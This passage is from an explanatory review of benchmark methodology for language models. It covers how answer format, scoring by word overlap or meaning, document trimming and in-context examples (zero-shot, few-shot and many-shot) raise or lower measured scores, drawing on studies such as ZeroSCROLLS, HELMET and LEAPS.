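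*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) turns this into a formula. For each option, take the total probability of all its synonyms, including the option itself, and subtract the probability of the option alone. The sum over all options is the amount of competition:

competition = Σ [P(all synonyms of the option | question) − P(the option | question)].

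In the example it is 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30, if "notebook" has no synonyms. Competition cannot change the winner if the probability outside the listed options is smaller than the gap between the top two options. Here 55% lies outside the options and the gap is 5 points, so competition could change the winner. If the model had given "computer" 60% and "notebook" 20%, the remaining 20% could not have closed the 40-point gap. As the paper's title indicates, moving probability onto the options does not always raise accuracy, so synonyms explain only some of the errors.

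Holtzman and colleagues correct for this by comparing the probability the model assigns to each option given the question with the probability it assigns given only the type of task. Brown and colleagues had made a similar correction for GPT-3 on three datasets, where it improved results on the development questions.

Lettered options avoid the problem of synonyms, but the model then has to map its answer to a letter, which researchers call symbol binding. In an example from *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), the prompt states that corn is yellow and asks what colour corn is. The model has to choose "yellow" and find the letter beside it. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) also treats deciding on an answer and binding it to a symbol as two stages of the computation.

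Models differ greatly in this skill, according to *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022). OpenAI's Codex was good at it and generally answered more accurately when the prompt listed lettered options than when the evaluator compared the probabilities of whole answers. The paper concludes that earlier tests, which rarely used letters, had underestimated how well language models could answer multiple-choice questions. Letters can also lower a score, as they did for GPT-NeoX-20B in Biderman and colleagues' comparison.

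Binding is part of compliance in the three-part breakdown, but a binding failure is harder to notice than a badly worded reply. When a model writes out its answers, an evaluator can read them and see that "carbon dioxide" was right in substance. If the evaluator instead compares the probabilities of four letters, the model always produces a valid choice, so the evaluator cannot tell a model that fails to bind letters to answers from one that lacks the knowledge.

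### When a model masters each format

In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) studied when OLMo-3-7B became able to answer questions in each format during its training. The model's developers have published copies saved at many points during training, and the team tested 105 of them on 230 simple facts about capitals, official languages, landmarks, company headquarters and musicians' instruments. Some prompts were plain sentences to complete. The others contained an instruction, a note on how to format the answer and the question, with no solved examples.

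A fact counted as reliably retrieved when the model gave the right answer an average probability above 0.6 across ten wordings, after rescaling so that guessing scored zero. The model counted as competent in a format once it could retrieve at least a quarter of the facts in that format.

| Format | What the model has to do | Competent from |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | continue "The capital city of France is" | 70,000 steps |
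| Fill in the blank | supply the missing word in a sentence | 70,000 steps |
| Open question | answer a direct question | 85,000 steps |
| Multiple choice | pick the right one of four options | 99,000 steps |
| Negated multiple choice | pick the option that is *not* the capital | 868,000 steps |
| True or false | judge a statement | the long-context stage, after the main training |

The saved copies were about 14,000 steps apart, so the first four rows differ by only one or two copies. But the model could not answer negated multiple-choice questions until more than halfway through the main stage of training, about 800,000 steps after it could complete the same facts as sentences. A test at 500,000 steps that used only negated questions would have shown little sign of facts the model had been able to state for most of its training up to then.

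The rest of the study suggests that the facts themselves are partly tied to the format, although this delay could be explained just by the model overlooking the word "not". If a model kept each fact in one place, a fact it could retrieve in one format should be available in every other format in which it was competent. In 47.9% of the fact and format combinations the team could test, the model still could not retrieve the fact by the time it should have. The figure was 50.3% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

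Transfer also depended on direction. Facts that the model could complete as sentences were available in the other formats 62% to 94% of the time. Facts that it could pick out in ordinary or negated multiple choice were available in other formats only 3% to 42% of the time, except in true-or-false questions, where the rates were higher. Elhelo and colleagues point out that choosing between options takes less knowledge of a fact than producing it.

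They also searched four other models for the components behind particular answers. On questions about official languages, switching off the components for one fact in one format cut accuracy on that combination by 29% to 89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, or on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. When the models reasoned in writing before answering, they regained much of the lost accuracy, apparently by drawing on what they had stored for other formats.

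This is direct evidence against the independence assumption in the simple formula. A statistical test on the 7-billion-parameter model rejected the hypothesis that a question's difficulty is just the difficulty of the fact plus that of the format. In the final model, the particular pairing of fact and format accounted for 23% of the variation in the answers' log-probabilities. For the facts tested, "skill" is therefore not a single quantity shared by all formats, and a score in one format partly measures what the model can retrieve in that format. The study covers only simple, well-known facts, and demonstrations might have narrowed the differences.

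### What "never seen" can mean

Strictly, a format is unseen only if it appears nowhere in the model's training data. For a model trained on much of the public web, this is hard to establish and probably rare. Different parts of a test can be new. The questions may be new but laid out like an ordinary school exam. The layout may be new but the task familiar, as when a film review comes with a made-up set of labels. Or every element may be familiar and only the combination new. GPT-3's training data must have included many worksheets with blanks and lists with arrows, but perhaps few texts in which a blank, an arrow and a single word followed a short story.

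An evaluator can search the training data if the developer publishes it, but for most commercial models outsiders have no data to search. A search finds exact or nearly exact strings, so it works better for test questions than for formats. For example, a search for a layout with arrows can miss the same layout with dashes. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's data for overlaps with their benchmarks and meant to remove them, but a bug left some in, including a sizeable minority of LAMBADA. They judged the effect on the LAMBADA score negligible. Xie and colleagues note that it is difficult to test whether a large training set contains a task, which is one reason they built their own.

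Another approach is to construct a format that is new to the model. Pan and colleagues first replaced labels with numbers, but found that the models associated even "0" with "negative" from their training. They therefore paired labels and symbols at random for each prompt, so that the models could not have already learned the pairing. This guarantees that the rule is new, but not that the layout around it is. A layout invented after the model's training data was collected also avoids exact matches with that data, but the model may have trained on something similar.

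Familiarity is a matter of degree, and its effects are often easier to observe than its source. An evaluator can put the same questions in two formats and compare the scores, as Elhelo and colleagues did with their facts, or sort the wrong answers, as Long and colleagues did, and count how many failed only on form. If a large share of the errors are acceptable answers in the wrong wording, the format was new enough to distort the score, whatever the training data contained. A low count is less reassuring if the scorer compared the probabilities of letters, because errors of form then don't show up in the answers.

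## What happened when long-document tests were given without examples?

When a test document nearly fills the context window, the evaluator can only describe the required answer in words, not show examples of it. In *ZeroSCROLLS*, Shaham, Ivgi and colleagues (2023) did this for ten tasks, then checked by hand what the scores had missed. The models they tested are long out of date, but few studies have measured so directly how much an answer's form can lower its score.

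### Ten tasks with instructions only

Four of the tasks require summaries or longer answers about a meeting or a story. Three require short answers to questions about scientific papers (Qasper), novels and film scripts (NarrativeQA), or sets of 20 Wikipedia paragraphs (MuSiQue). QuALITY is a multiple-choice test on stories and articles. The team invented the other two tasks. In one, the model estimates what percentage of 50 hotel reviews are positive, and in the other, it puts shuffled chapter summaries back in order. The average input ranges from about 1,700 words in MuSiQue to about 49,000 in NarrativeQA.

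Every prompt began with an instruction that described the task and the form of the answer, followed by the document and the question, with no examples. For NarrativeQA, the instruction was to answer as concisely as possible, "using a single phrase if possible". If the document was too long for the model, the team cut it short and added a note that the rest was missing. The team also told chatbots not to explain their answers to the short-answer, multiple-choice and two new tasks, and told Claude to put its final answer to these between tags, as Anthropic's documentation recommended.

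GPT-4 had the highest average score, 41.7, followed by Claude 1.3 with 39.1. Flan-UL2, an open model with 20 billion parameters, averaged only 30.6. On all three short-answer tasks, however, one of these weaker models beat GPT-4:

| Task | GPT-4 | Claude 1.3 | Flan-UL2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA (word overlap) | 27.6 | 32.6 | 25.5 |
| Qasper (word overlap) | 50.7 | 52.3 | 56.9 |
| MuSiQue (word overlap) | 41.1 | 36.1 | 51.3 |
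| QuALITY (accuracy) | 89.2 | 84.8 | 75.6 |

On QuALITY, where the scoring program took the first valid letter in the reply, GPT-4 scored almost 14 points higher than Flan-UL2. This suggested that GPT-4's trouble with the other three tasks came more from how it phrased its answers than from poor reading comprehension.

Shaham and colleagues drew 100 questions each from NarrativeQA, Qasper and MuSiQue and judged whether the answers were correct, ignoring their form. By this measure, GPT-4 did better than Claude on NarrativeQA and better than Flan-UL2 on Qasper. Flan-UL2 kept its lead on MuSiQue, but the gap was smaller than in the automatic scores. The team then checked 200 NarrativeQA answers for form alone. Claude followed the requested form in 191 of them and GPT-4 in only 71, because GPT-4 tended to write complete sentences.

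GPT-4 lost most of these points on compliance, rather than recognition or skill, even though the instruction had told it what to do. The samples are small, and the two chatbots got slightly different prompts. The tags may have helped Claude keep its answers short, or at least separate them from surrounding text. Neither limitation changes the main result, that the automatic score ranked the two models in the wrong order on NarrativeQA.

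### How word overlap penalises a correct sentence

The score for the short-answer tasks was F1, which compares the words of an answer with those of a reference answer. The program first converts everything to lower case and drops punctuation and common words such as "the" and "in". It then computes precision, the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, and recall, the share of the reference's words that also occur in the answer. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to

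F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference).

Suppose the question is where Anna hid the letter, and the reference answer is "the old piano". After the program drops "the", two words remain.

| Answer | Words counted | Shared | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old piano | 2 | 2 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Anna hid the letter in the old piano. | 5 | 2 | 40% | 100% | 0.57 |
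| Anna hid the letter in the old piano, where her brother found it. | 7 | 2 | 29% | 100% | 0.44 |
| The old desk | 2 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |

The first three answers are correct, but each extra word lowers precision, and the third scores lower than the wrong answer "the old desk". If wrong answers shared no words with the references, a model that answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, always in sentences like the second answer, would score about 34, while a model that answered only 50 correctly, but in the exact words of the references, would score 50.

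Summaries have a similar problem. ZeroSCROLLS scores them with ROUGE, which measures the overlap in words and word sequences between a summary and a reference. For the government reports, the instruction asked for a one-page summary, and every model wrote less than the human experts had. GPT-4 scored 26.3, while CoLT5, a model fine-tuned on that dataset, scored 41.0. CoLT5 could also read twice as much of each report, so its advantage did not come only from knowing the expected style. But a baseline that copied 500 consecutive words from a random place in the report scored 22.6, ahead of ChatGPT's 21.3. A random excerpt is hardly a better summary than ChatGPT's, so its length and copied vocabulary must have raised its score.

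On the chapter-sorting task, a reply that does not list every chapter exactly once scores zero. Other replies are scored by the percentage of chapter pairs in the right order, so random orders average 50%. Flan-UL2 scored 14.0% and T0pp, another open model, scored 0.0%. Scores this far below 50% mean that most of their replies were invalid. Some of these models may have misinterpreted the required format, but trimming may also have removed some of the summaries, in which case the input did not show every chapter that had to be listed.

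### What trimming a document costs

Shaham and colleagues isolated the effect of trimming by running the largest Flan-T5 model (11 billion parameters) at five input limits, with the same questions and instructions each time.

| Input limit (tokens) | Average of ten tasks | Qasper | QuALITY | NarrativeQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 17.1 | 15.3 | 48.2 | 17.6 |
| 1,024 | 20.8 | 25.5 | 53.2 | 18.9 |
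| 2,048 | 24.9 | 35.7 | 59.8 | 20.9 |
| 4,096 | 29.1 | 46.5 | 70.8 | 22.2 |
| 8,192 | 29.9 | 48.3 | 75.2 | 19.3 |

The Qasper score more than tripled. The NarrativeQA score hardly changed, probably because even the highest limit, 8,192 tokens, covers only a small part of a typical book. At roughly three-quarters of an English word per token, that limit holds about 6,000 words, while the average NarrativeQA input has 49,000.

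These figures give a rough estimate of how many points a model loses when a demonstration takes space from the test document. Suppose the window has 4,096 tokens and a demonstration uses half of them. Flan-T5 would then read only 2,048 tokens of the document, and its score would fall by about 4 points on average and by about 11 on both Qasper and QuALITY. The demonstration would have to add more than that to be worthwhile. If the window has 8,192 tokens, giving up half would lower the score by less than a point on average. The loss therefore depends on how much useful text the demonstration displaces and on how well the model uses long inputs. Claude gained 2.8 points when its limit rose from 4,096 to 8,000 tokens, more than Flan-T5 gained from a similar increase.

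Trimming a document can also remove the passage needed to answer a question. In 30 of its 200 NarrativeQA replies, GPT-4 wrote that it could not answer because the text did not contain the information. Claude did so in only 5, although its window was about the same size. If the passage was missing, GPT-4's reply was accurate but would have scored close to zero, while a lucky guess could have earned points.

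### Examples with the document left out

Yen, Gao and colleagues (2024) wanted to avoid zero-shot prompts in *HELMET*, a benchmark they revised in 2025. They tested 59 models on seven kinds of tasks with inputs of up to 128K tokens (131,072). Zero-shot prompts led to inconsistent answer formats, especially from base models, which might give a long answer where a short one was required. Most long-document tests also worked only for models that could follow instructions, so the many researchers who use base models to study longer context windows had to rely on perplexity or on artificial tests, such as finding one planted sentence in a long text.

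The team therefore put two demonstrations in the prompt for nearly every task. Complete demonstrations for questions about a novel would have needed two more novels. Cutting the test document to make room would have been expensive for strong models: on long-document questions, Gemini 1.5 Pro's average score rose from 35.5 with 8K tokens of input to 59.6 with 128K. (Weaker models could not always use the extra text. Mistral-Nemo's score fell from 31.0 to 22.5.) Instead, the team replaced the document in each demonstration with a short placeholder phrase. A prompt of this kind might look like this:

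```
Read the story and answer the question as briefly as you can.

Story: [text of the story]
Question: What does the captain throw overboard?
Answer: his logbook

Story: [text of the story]
Question: Who inherits the mill?
Answer: the youngest daughter

Story: (the real document, up to about 130,000 tokens)
Question: Where does Anna hide the letter?
Answer:
```

The two examples take up perhaps a hundred tokens. They show that the answer should be a two- or three-word phrase with no explanation, but they cannot show how to find the answer in a long text.

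To measure the effect, the team ran 11 models with and without the two demonstrations at the full 128K length, three times each. Of the five tasks in this comparison, only the two about novels use placeholders:

- **Lookup:** find the value that belongs to a given key in a long list of random identifiers.
- **Passages:** answer a factual question from a large set of Wikipedia passages.
- **Ranking:** list the ten passages most relevant to a query, by number.
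- **Novel, choice:** answer a multiple-choice question about a novel.
- **Novel, short answer:** answer a question about a novel in a few words.

The three base models gave these results, with the zero-shot score before each arrow and the two-shot score after it:

| Base model | Lookup | Passages | Ranking | Novel, choice | Novel, short answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77.3 → 98.0 | 45.7 → 44.9 | 0.1 → 7.5 | 55.3 → 53.3 | 36.1 → 36.6 |
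| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.3 → 54.0 | 40.2 → 42.3 | 0.1 → 6.0 | 43.0 → 40.7 | 31.3 → 31.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.0 → 34.3 | 25.1 → 23.2 | 0.3 → 4.8 | 23.0 → 22.7 | 18.9 → 18.9 |

The demonstrations helped most with lookup and ranking, whose inputs and outputs look least like ordinary prose. Without demonstrations, the base models scored practically zero on ranking, a result that would have been easy to mistake for a complete inability to judge relevance. But the placeholder demonstrations, which the team designed partly for base models, made no clear difference to those models. The small losses on multiple choice are within the variation between runs.

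Among the instruction-tuned models the pattern was different. The table leaves out lookup, where six of the eight already scored above 92% without demonstrations.

| Instruction-tuned model | Passages | Ranking | Novel, choice | Novel, short answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 58.5 → 61.9 | 46.6 → 48.7 | 75.3 → 72.7 | 29.8 → 48.6 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 59.4 → 63.0 | 42.7 → 46.8 | 73.7 → 76.3 | 49.1 → 51.3 |
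| GPT-4o-mini | 57.8 → 60.4 | 24.8 → 31.4 | 72.0 → 69.3 | 28.8 → 47.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.2 → 59.2 | 57.1 → 58.4 | 83.6 → 83.3 | 46.4 → 47.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 53.7 → 51.5 | 44.9 → 49.9 | 73.9 → 77.1 | 48.2 → 49.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.4 → 48.9 | 5.4 → 13.8 | 49.7 → 52.0 | 29.1 → 37.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.2 → 42.8 | 0.2 → 0.9 | 36.0 → 40.0 | 17.8 → 19.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.3 → 22.9 | 0.0 → 0.5 | 16.0 → 16.3 | 12.6 → 12.7 |

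The largest gains, 18 to 19 points, came on short answers about novels, although the examples contained no novel. The scoring rules probably explain this. Short answers about novels are scored by word overlap, which penalises full sentences, and two examples of a brief answer were apparently enough to stop two of the GPT-4o models from writing too much. An example might have helped GPT-4 on NarrativeQA in the same way. On the passages task, an answer counts as correct if it contains the expected words anywhere, so full sentences are not penalised, and examples changed the scores by less than 4 points in either direction.

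On questions about novels, the May version of GPT-4o scored 49.1 without demonstrations and the August version scored 29.8, but the gap shrank to less than 3 points when demonstrations were added. Instruction tuning also appeared to make Llama 3.1 8B worse at these questions in the zero-shot test, where the tuned version scored 29.1 and the base model 36.1. With demonstrations, the tuned version was slightly ahead.

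Yen and colleagues conclude that demonstrations significantly benefit both base and instruction-tuned models, but their figures show this for only some combinations of model and task. They also credit better prompting, including demonstrations, for the recovery of the small Llama 3.2 models, which had done very poorly on an earlier benchmark, ∞Bench. On ∞Bench's version of the questions about novels, the 3B base model scored 1.3 on multiple choice and 1.2 on short answers. On HELMET's version, it scored 43.0 and 31.3 without any demonstrations. The improvement on these two tasks must therefore have come from something other than demonstrations, such as the revised instructions or the more careful extraction of answers.

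### Grading by meaning

Demonstrations do not always get a model to answer in the right format. On NarrativeQA, Claude 3.5 Sonnet added so much conversational text that its F1 score was only 16.2, below the 23.8 of the far smaller Llama 3.2 3B. When Yen and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the same task by meaning, Claude scored 43.3 and Llama 36.7.

The grader sees the question, the reference answers and the model's answer, but not the novel. It gives 0 or 1 for fluency and 0 to 3 for correctness. The score is the product of the two, rescaled to a maximum of 100. A fluent answer that is correct but includes irrelevant material gets 1 × 2 = 2 out of 3, or 67. A correct full sentence gets full marks if everything in it is relevant, so the sentence about Anna and the piano would no longer lose points.

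To score a summary, GPT-4o splits the reference into separate claims and checks how many appear in the model's summary (recall). It also checks how many of the summary's sentences the reference supports (precision). The team compared samples of these judgements with human ones using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. For summaries of novels, kappa was 0.91 for precision and 0.76 for recall. Most disagreements were over claims that a summary only partly covered, which GPT-4o tended to judge more leniently than humans did.

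Grading by meaning also detects differences that word overlap misses. As GPT-4o's input grew from 8K to 128K tokens, the ROUGE score of its summaries of novels rose only from 15.9 to 17.0, while the grade for meaning rose from 13.6 to 32.9. A Mistral model that repeated one sentence hundreds of times got a ROUGE score of 12.3 but a grade of zero for meaning.

Elsewhere, HELMET deliberately penalises failures of form. Claude often left out the citations or rankings that a task required, and HELMET argues that a benchmark should penalise such omissions because users need models to follow instructions. The penalty is reasonable if the score is meant to predict how useful a model will be under those instructions, but it is an error if the score is meant to measure what the model understood.

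### Benchmarks in 2026

A more recent benchmark, *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026), avoids many of these difficulties through its task design. It tests whether models can keep track of changes over a long input, or learn a pattern from many observations. Yen, Mani and colleagues ran 30 models on inputs of 8K to 512K tokens. Several tasks include one or two complete but very short demonstrations. In the chess task, for example, the model predicts a player's next move from a long record of earlier games, and each of the two demonstrations contains only two earlier games and one unfinished game. Unlike a placeholder, a miniature example shows the whole procedure, but it requires a task that still makes sense at a small scale, which a question about the plot of a novel usually doesn't.

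In some of the pattern-learning tasks, the long input consists of solved cases. In the forecasting task, for example, the model receives earlier questions with news articles and outcomes, followed by a new question. The solved cases provide both the evidence and the format for the answer.

Most answers in LEAPS are under ten tokens long, such as a chess move, a number or a letter. The team scores them by exact match or by their distance from the correct value, and avoids word overlap and grading by another model, which it considers noisy. Instruction-tuned models get 256 extra tokens for any conversational text around the answer, and reasoning models get about 16,000 for their reasoning. Some reasoning models still ran out of tokens before answering, which the team scores like any other failure.

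Yen and colleagues also report what a simple guessing strategy would score on most tasks, which helps show when a model has learned nothing from the input. In one task, the model tracks balls hidden under cups as the cups change places. At 512K tokens, leading models of mid-2026 often did no better than guessing on this task. The models always named a position for exactly the balls they were asked about, so answer format does not explain the low scores.

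HELMET and LEAPS have the same lead author, so they are weak evidence of a general trend. But Yandex, which worked on neither, also kept examples in its long-dialogue test, by asking several questions about one dialogue. Each of the three methods saves space by leaving out, shortening or sharing the long text, and keeps the part of each example that shows what an answer looks like.

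## How much do examples raise scores, and when do they lower them?

Evaluators can measure the effect of examples only on tasks where the prompt has room for them. On those tasks, adding examples has raised scores by more than 30 points and lowered them by nearly as many, even within a single experiment. GPT-3, a base model, scored higher or about the same with examples on most tests. Models trained to follow instructions or to reason tend to gain less, and on some tasks they do better without examples.

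### GPT-3's scores in 2020

The gains from examples were uneven in seven results that Brown and colleagues reported for GPT-3. The DROP scores measure word overlap, and the other scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test | What GPT-3 had to do | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQuestions | answer a factual question | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| Natural Questions | answer a factual question | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 |
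| DROP | count or calculate from a passage | 23.6 | 34.3 | 36.5 |
| TriviaQA | answer a trivia question | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| RACE-h | choose an answer about an exam text | 45.5 | 45.9 | 46.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | choose an answer to a science question | 51.4 | 53.2 | 51.5 |
| Winograd | decide what a pronoun refers to | 88.3 | 89.7 | 88.6 |

The form of the answer probably explains much of the difference. In the first four tests, GPT-3 had to write the answer, and the answer key accepted only certain wordings. In the last three, the evaluators compared the probabilities of fixed options, so GPT-3 could not lose points by phrasing an answer badly. But the score on OpenBookQA, another science test with fixed options, rose from 57.6% to 65.4%. On Winograd, GPT-3 was already within a few points of human performance, which left little room for a gain, and some of the test items had appeared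 in its training data.

One example often produced most of the gain. On DROP, it accounted for 10.7 of the 12.9 points. In Romanian-to-English translation, the score rose from 19.9 with no examples to 38.6 with one, and only to 39.5 with 64. A single pair of sentences cannot teach a model Romanian, so GPT-3 must already have learned far more of the language than its zero-shot score suggested. On WebQuestions, however, the first example accounted for only 40% of the gain.

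Examples did not help when a model lacked the skill being tested. With 32 examples, GPT-3 scored 49.4% on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, where guessing would score 50%. On ANLI, a difficult test of whether one statement follows from another, all the smaller GPT-3 models scored close to the 33% expected from guessing, even with examples.

Brown and colleagues also noticed that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often grew with model size. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, zero-shot accuracy rose steadily with size, and few-shot accuracy rose faster. They suggested that larger models are better at learning from the prompt. A zero-shot comparison of these base models would therefore have understated the advantage of size.

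### Thousands of examples

GPT-3's window typically held 10 to 100 examples. In *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024) tested whether scores would keep rising with more examples. They had several models sort short texts into categories, such as the reason for a bank customer's message. The models included the original Llama 2, with a window of about 4,000 tokens, and a version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 that other researchers had trained further to handle 80,000.

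Accuracy kept rising past 2,000 examples. Going from 10 to 1,000 examples raised it by up to 50.8 points, and by 36.8 on average for the 80,000-token version. The table gives each version's best accuracy with randomly chosen examples. The third column is 4,096 tokens divided by the average length of an example.

| Dataset | Categories | Examples that fit in 4,096 tokens | Original Llama 2 | 80,000-token version |
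|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 180 | 82.3% | 90.0% |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 172 | 61.4% | 77.2% |
| NLU | 68 | 197 | 76.9% | 87.5% |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 149 | 56.4% | 88.1% |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 183 | 60.9% | 89.3% |

The extra training may account for part of the difference, but the longer window helped most on the two datasets with the most categories, as one would expect. If all 151 categories in Clinic-150 were equally common, a random draw of 183 examples would miss about 45 of them, while a draw of 1,000 would probably miss none.

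The gains from examples seem to come mostly from looking up similar cases. Accuracy hardly changed when each example could draw only on its neighbours, while the test question could still draw on all of them. On Banking-77, choosing examples similar to the test question instead of random ones raised accuracy by 51.5 points with one example and by 4.9 points with 1,500. The gains did not come from avoiding invented categories, because the models could output only valid ones.

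These gains differ from GPT-3's gain in Romanian because much of what the model gets from a thousand sorted messages is new information about where one category ends and the next begins. The zero-shot score is low without that information, but it doesn't underestimate what the model already knew.

Stronger models needed fewer examples. Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B between 50 and 3,000 examples from Clinic-150, this time without restricting the output. Accuracy levelled off early, and part of the initial rise came from the models giving fewer invalid categories.

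### Models trained to follow instructions

Instruction tuning gives a model practice in working from a description alone, so it should reduce the need for examples. İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving INSTRUCT Models for Free*, approached the question from the few-shot side. They took 18 base models and their instruction-tuned versions and mixed the weights of each pair:

mixed weights = base weights + λ × (tuned weights − base weights).

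Setting λ to 0 gives the base model, and setting it to 1 gives the fully tuned one. On 21 language tasks with examples in the prompt, the best λ was below 1 for all 18 pairs of base and tuned models, and often between 0.5 and 0.6. In nine of the pairs, the base model beat the fully tuned one. Llama 2 70B, for instance, averaged 64.8 as a base model, 60.9 after full tuning and 65.9 with λ = 0.25.

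Tuning thus did little for few-shot scores, but it can raise zero-shot scores considerably. In a 2022 experiment by Wang, Roberts and colleagues, it raised them by 9 points. If both results hold for the same model, tuning must narrow the gap between its zero-shot and few-shot scores. İrsoy and colleagues ran no zero-shot tests, but *FewMMBench* (2026) compares both conditions for models that accept images as well as text. With four or eight examples, the instruction-tuned models improved slightly or declined, while the base models gained much more, some by 10 points or more.

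Among instruction-tuned models, the weaker ones now often gain the most from examples, the reverse of the pattern in GPT-3's family. In *TextReasoningBench* (2026), adding four examples mostly raised GPT-5.2's text classification scores by 1% to 3% of their zero-shot level, with slightly larger gains on more subjective tasks such as detecting sarcasm. Qwen3-8B often gained more than 10%, though it lost about 4% on one dataset of questions. Examples can add little when a strong model already understands the instruction and gets most answers right.

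Even hundreds of examples may add only a few points. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini six tests of 200 questions each. The zero-shot prompts already specified the form of the answer. Average accuracy was 74.5% with no examples, 76.9% with 100, 77.8% with 200 and 76.9% with 300. On a fact-checking test, 200 examples raised accuracy from 80.5% to 86.5%, while on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage, accuracy fell from 90.0% to about 88%. With only 200 questions per test, a change of two points may well be due to chance. Choosing the five most similar examples for each question from a pool of 300 gave an average of 78.3%, slightly higher than any of the fixed sets.

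The effect of examples can vary between two parts of the same task. In *Standardizing Longitudinal Chest X-ray Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation*, Wang, Figueredo and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-32B decide whether each of 1,975 sentences from X-ray reports compared the image with an earlier one. Accuracy was 91.8% with no solved examples, 94.8% with three and 92.4% with five. When the model judged whether a disease had improved, worsened or stayed the same, it scored about 96% with zero, two or four examples.

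The zero-shot prompt for the comparison task included a hint, a list of eight words that often signal a comparison, such as "stable" and "again". When the team kept three solved examples and varied the word list, accuracy was 88.1% with no words, 86.4% with four, 94.8% with eight and 93.0% with twelve. Such hints therefore mattered at least as much as the solved examples. The scores also rise and fall irregularly, so the choice of examples and words probably mattered as well as their number.

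Large gains still occur, but they can have other causes. *LogicDiff* (2026) tests a diffusion language model, which fills in the tokens of an answer over several passes and not strictly from left to right. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model scored 22.0% with no examples and 70.0% with eight. The few-shot run also allowed answers of 512 tokens instead of 256, so the extra room may explain some of the 48-point gain. A new decoding method added 38.7 points zero-shot but nothing under the few-shot conditions. Its zero-shot gain came from problems that the ordinary method could solve with a better prompt and more space.

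### When examples get in the way of reasoning

A worked example also suggests how long an answer should be and how to reason towards it, which can lower the score of a model that has a better method of its own. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this on GSM8K with three models from 2024: Mathstral, which specialises in mathematics, and two general models, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. They tried between one and 16 examples, and the table shows the best result for each type.

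| Prompt | Mathstral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 83.8% | 88.6% | 67.3% |
| Problem and "Let's think step by step" | 86.1% | 90.9% | 81.4% |
| Examples from the dataset | 74.2% | 87.6% | 80.3% |
| Examples the model wrote itself | 83.6% | 89.6% | 77.7% |

Examples from the dataset lowered Mathstral's score by almost 10 points, even though each included a correct step-by-step solution. When the researchers used Mathstral's own correct solutions as examples instead, the loss almost disappeared. Pushkin and colleagues argue that imitating someone else's style distracts a model from solving the problem.

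Llama 3.1 gained 13 points from the dataset examples and slightly more from the short request to think step by step. Given only the problem, it sometimes stated an answer first and then wrote a justification for it. The gain came from prompting it to reason before answering, which a single sentence could do.

Examples can lower scores on tasks that require reasoning. In *TEMPER* (2026), instruction-tuned models averaged 80.9% on GSM8K when asked to reason step by step without examples and 74.9% with eight worked examples. In *DeepSEA* (2026), a benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, three examples that contained answers but no reasoning lowered scores in mathematics and science, probably because the models copied the short form and skipped the steps they needed. For most models, the same kind of example improved question answering and summaries, where the form of the answer was the harder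 part.

Examples can also lower the scores of reasoning models, even though these models write out their reasoning without being asked. *Absurd World* (2026) tests reasoning under altered versions of real-world rules. DeepSeek-R1-0528 answered everything correctly without examples, but scored between 88% and 98% with them, depending on the rules. Some non-reasoning models lost much more. Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 89% to 67% under one set of rules, though Qwen2.5 72B stayed at 97% or above throughout.

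### One example can help or hurt

The widest range of effects comes from a simple task. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) tested five instruction-tuned models on sorting 200 news articles into four categories: world, sports, business, and science and technology. The prompt named the categories and asked only for the category name. Scores are F1 averaged over the four categories, on a scale of 0 to 100.

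| Model | No examples | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash Lite | 88.6 | 89.6 | 92.2 | 89.8 | 91.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.5 | 82.5 | 87.5 | 89.1 | 89.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5 | 86.5 | 86.6 | 83.5 | 55.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.7 | 69.5 | 82.0 | 74.6 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.7 | 75.7 | 63.5 | 78.5 | 78.1 |

Adding a single example raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 34 points and lowered Llama 4 Scout's by 18, which moved Llama 3.1 8B from far below Scout to far above it. Llama 3.1 8B's gain is so large that it must already have been able to sort most of the articles.

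The losses are harder to interpret. Dwivedi and Soni propose that examples led Llama 3.3 70B to deliberate instead of naming the category, but they did not test this. One or two examples also cannot cover four categories, so they may have biased the model towards the categories shown. Dwivedi and Soni attribute the collapse in the small model's score at eight examples to an overlong prompt, but this is unlikely because HELMET ran the same model on inputs of 128K tokens.

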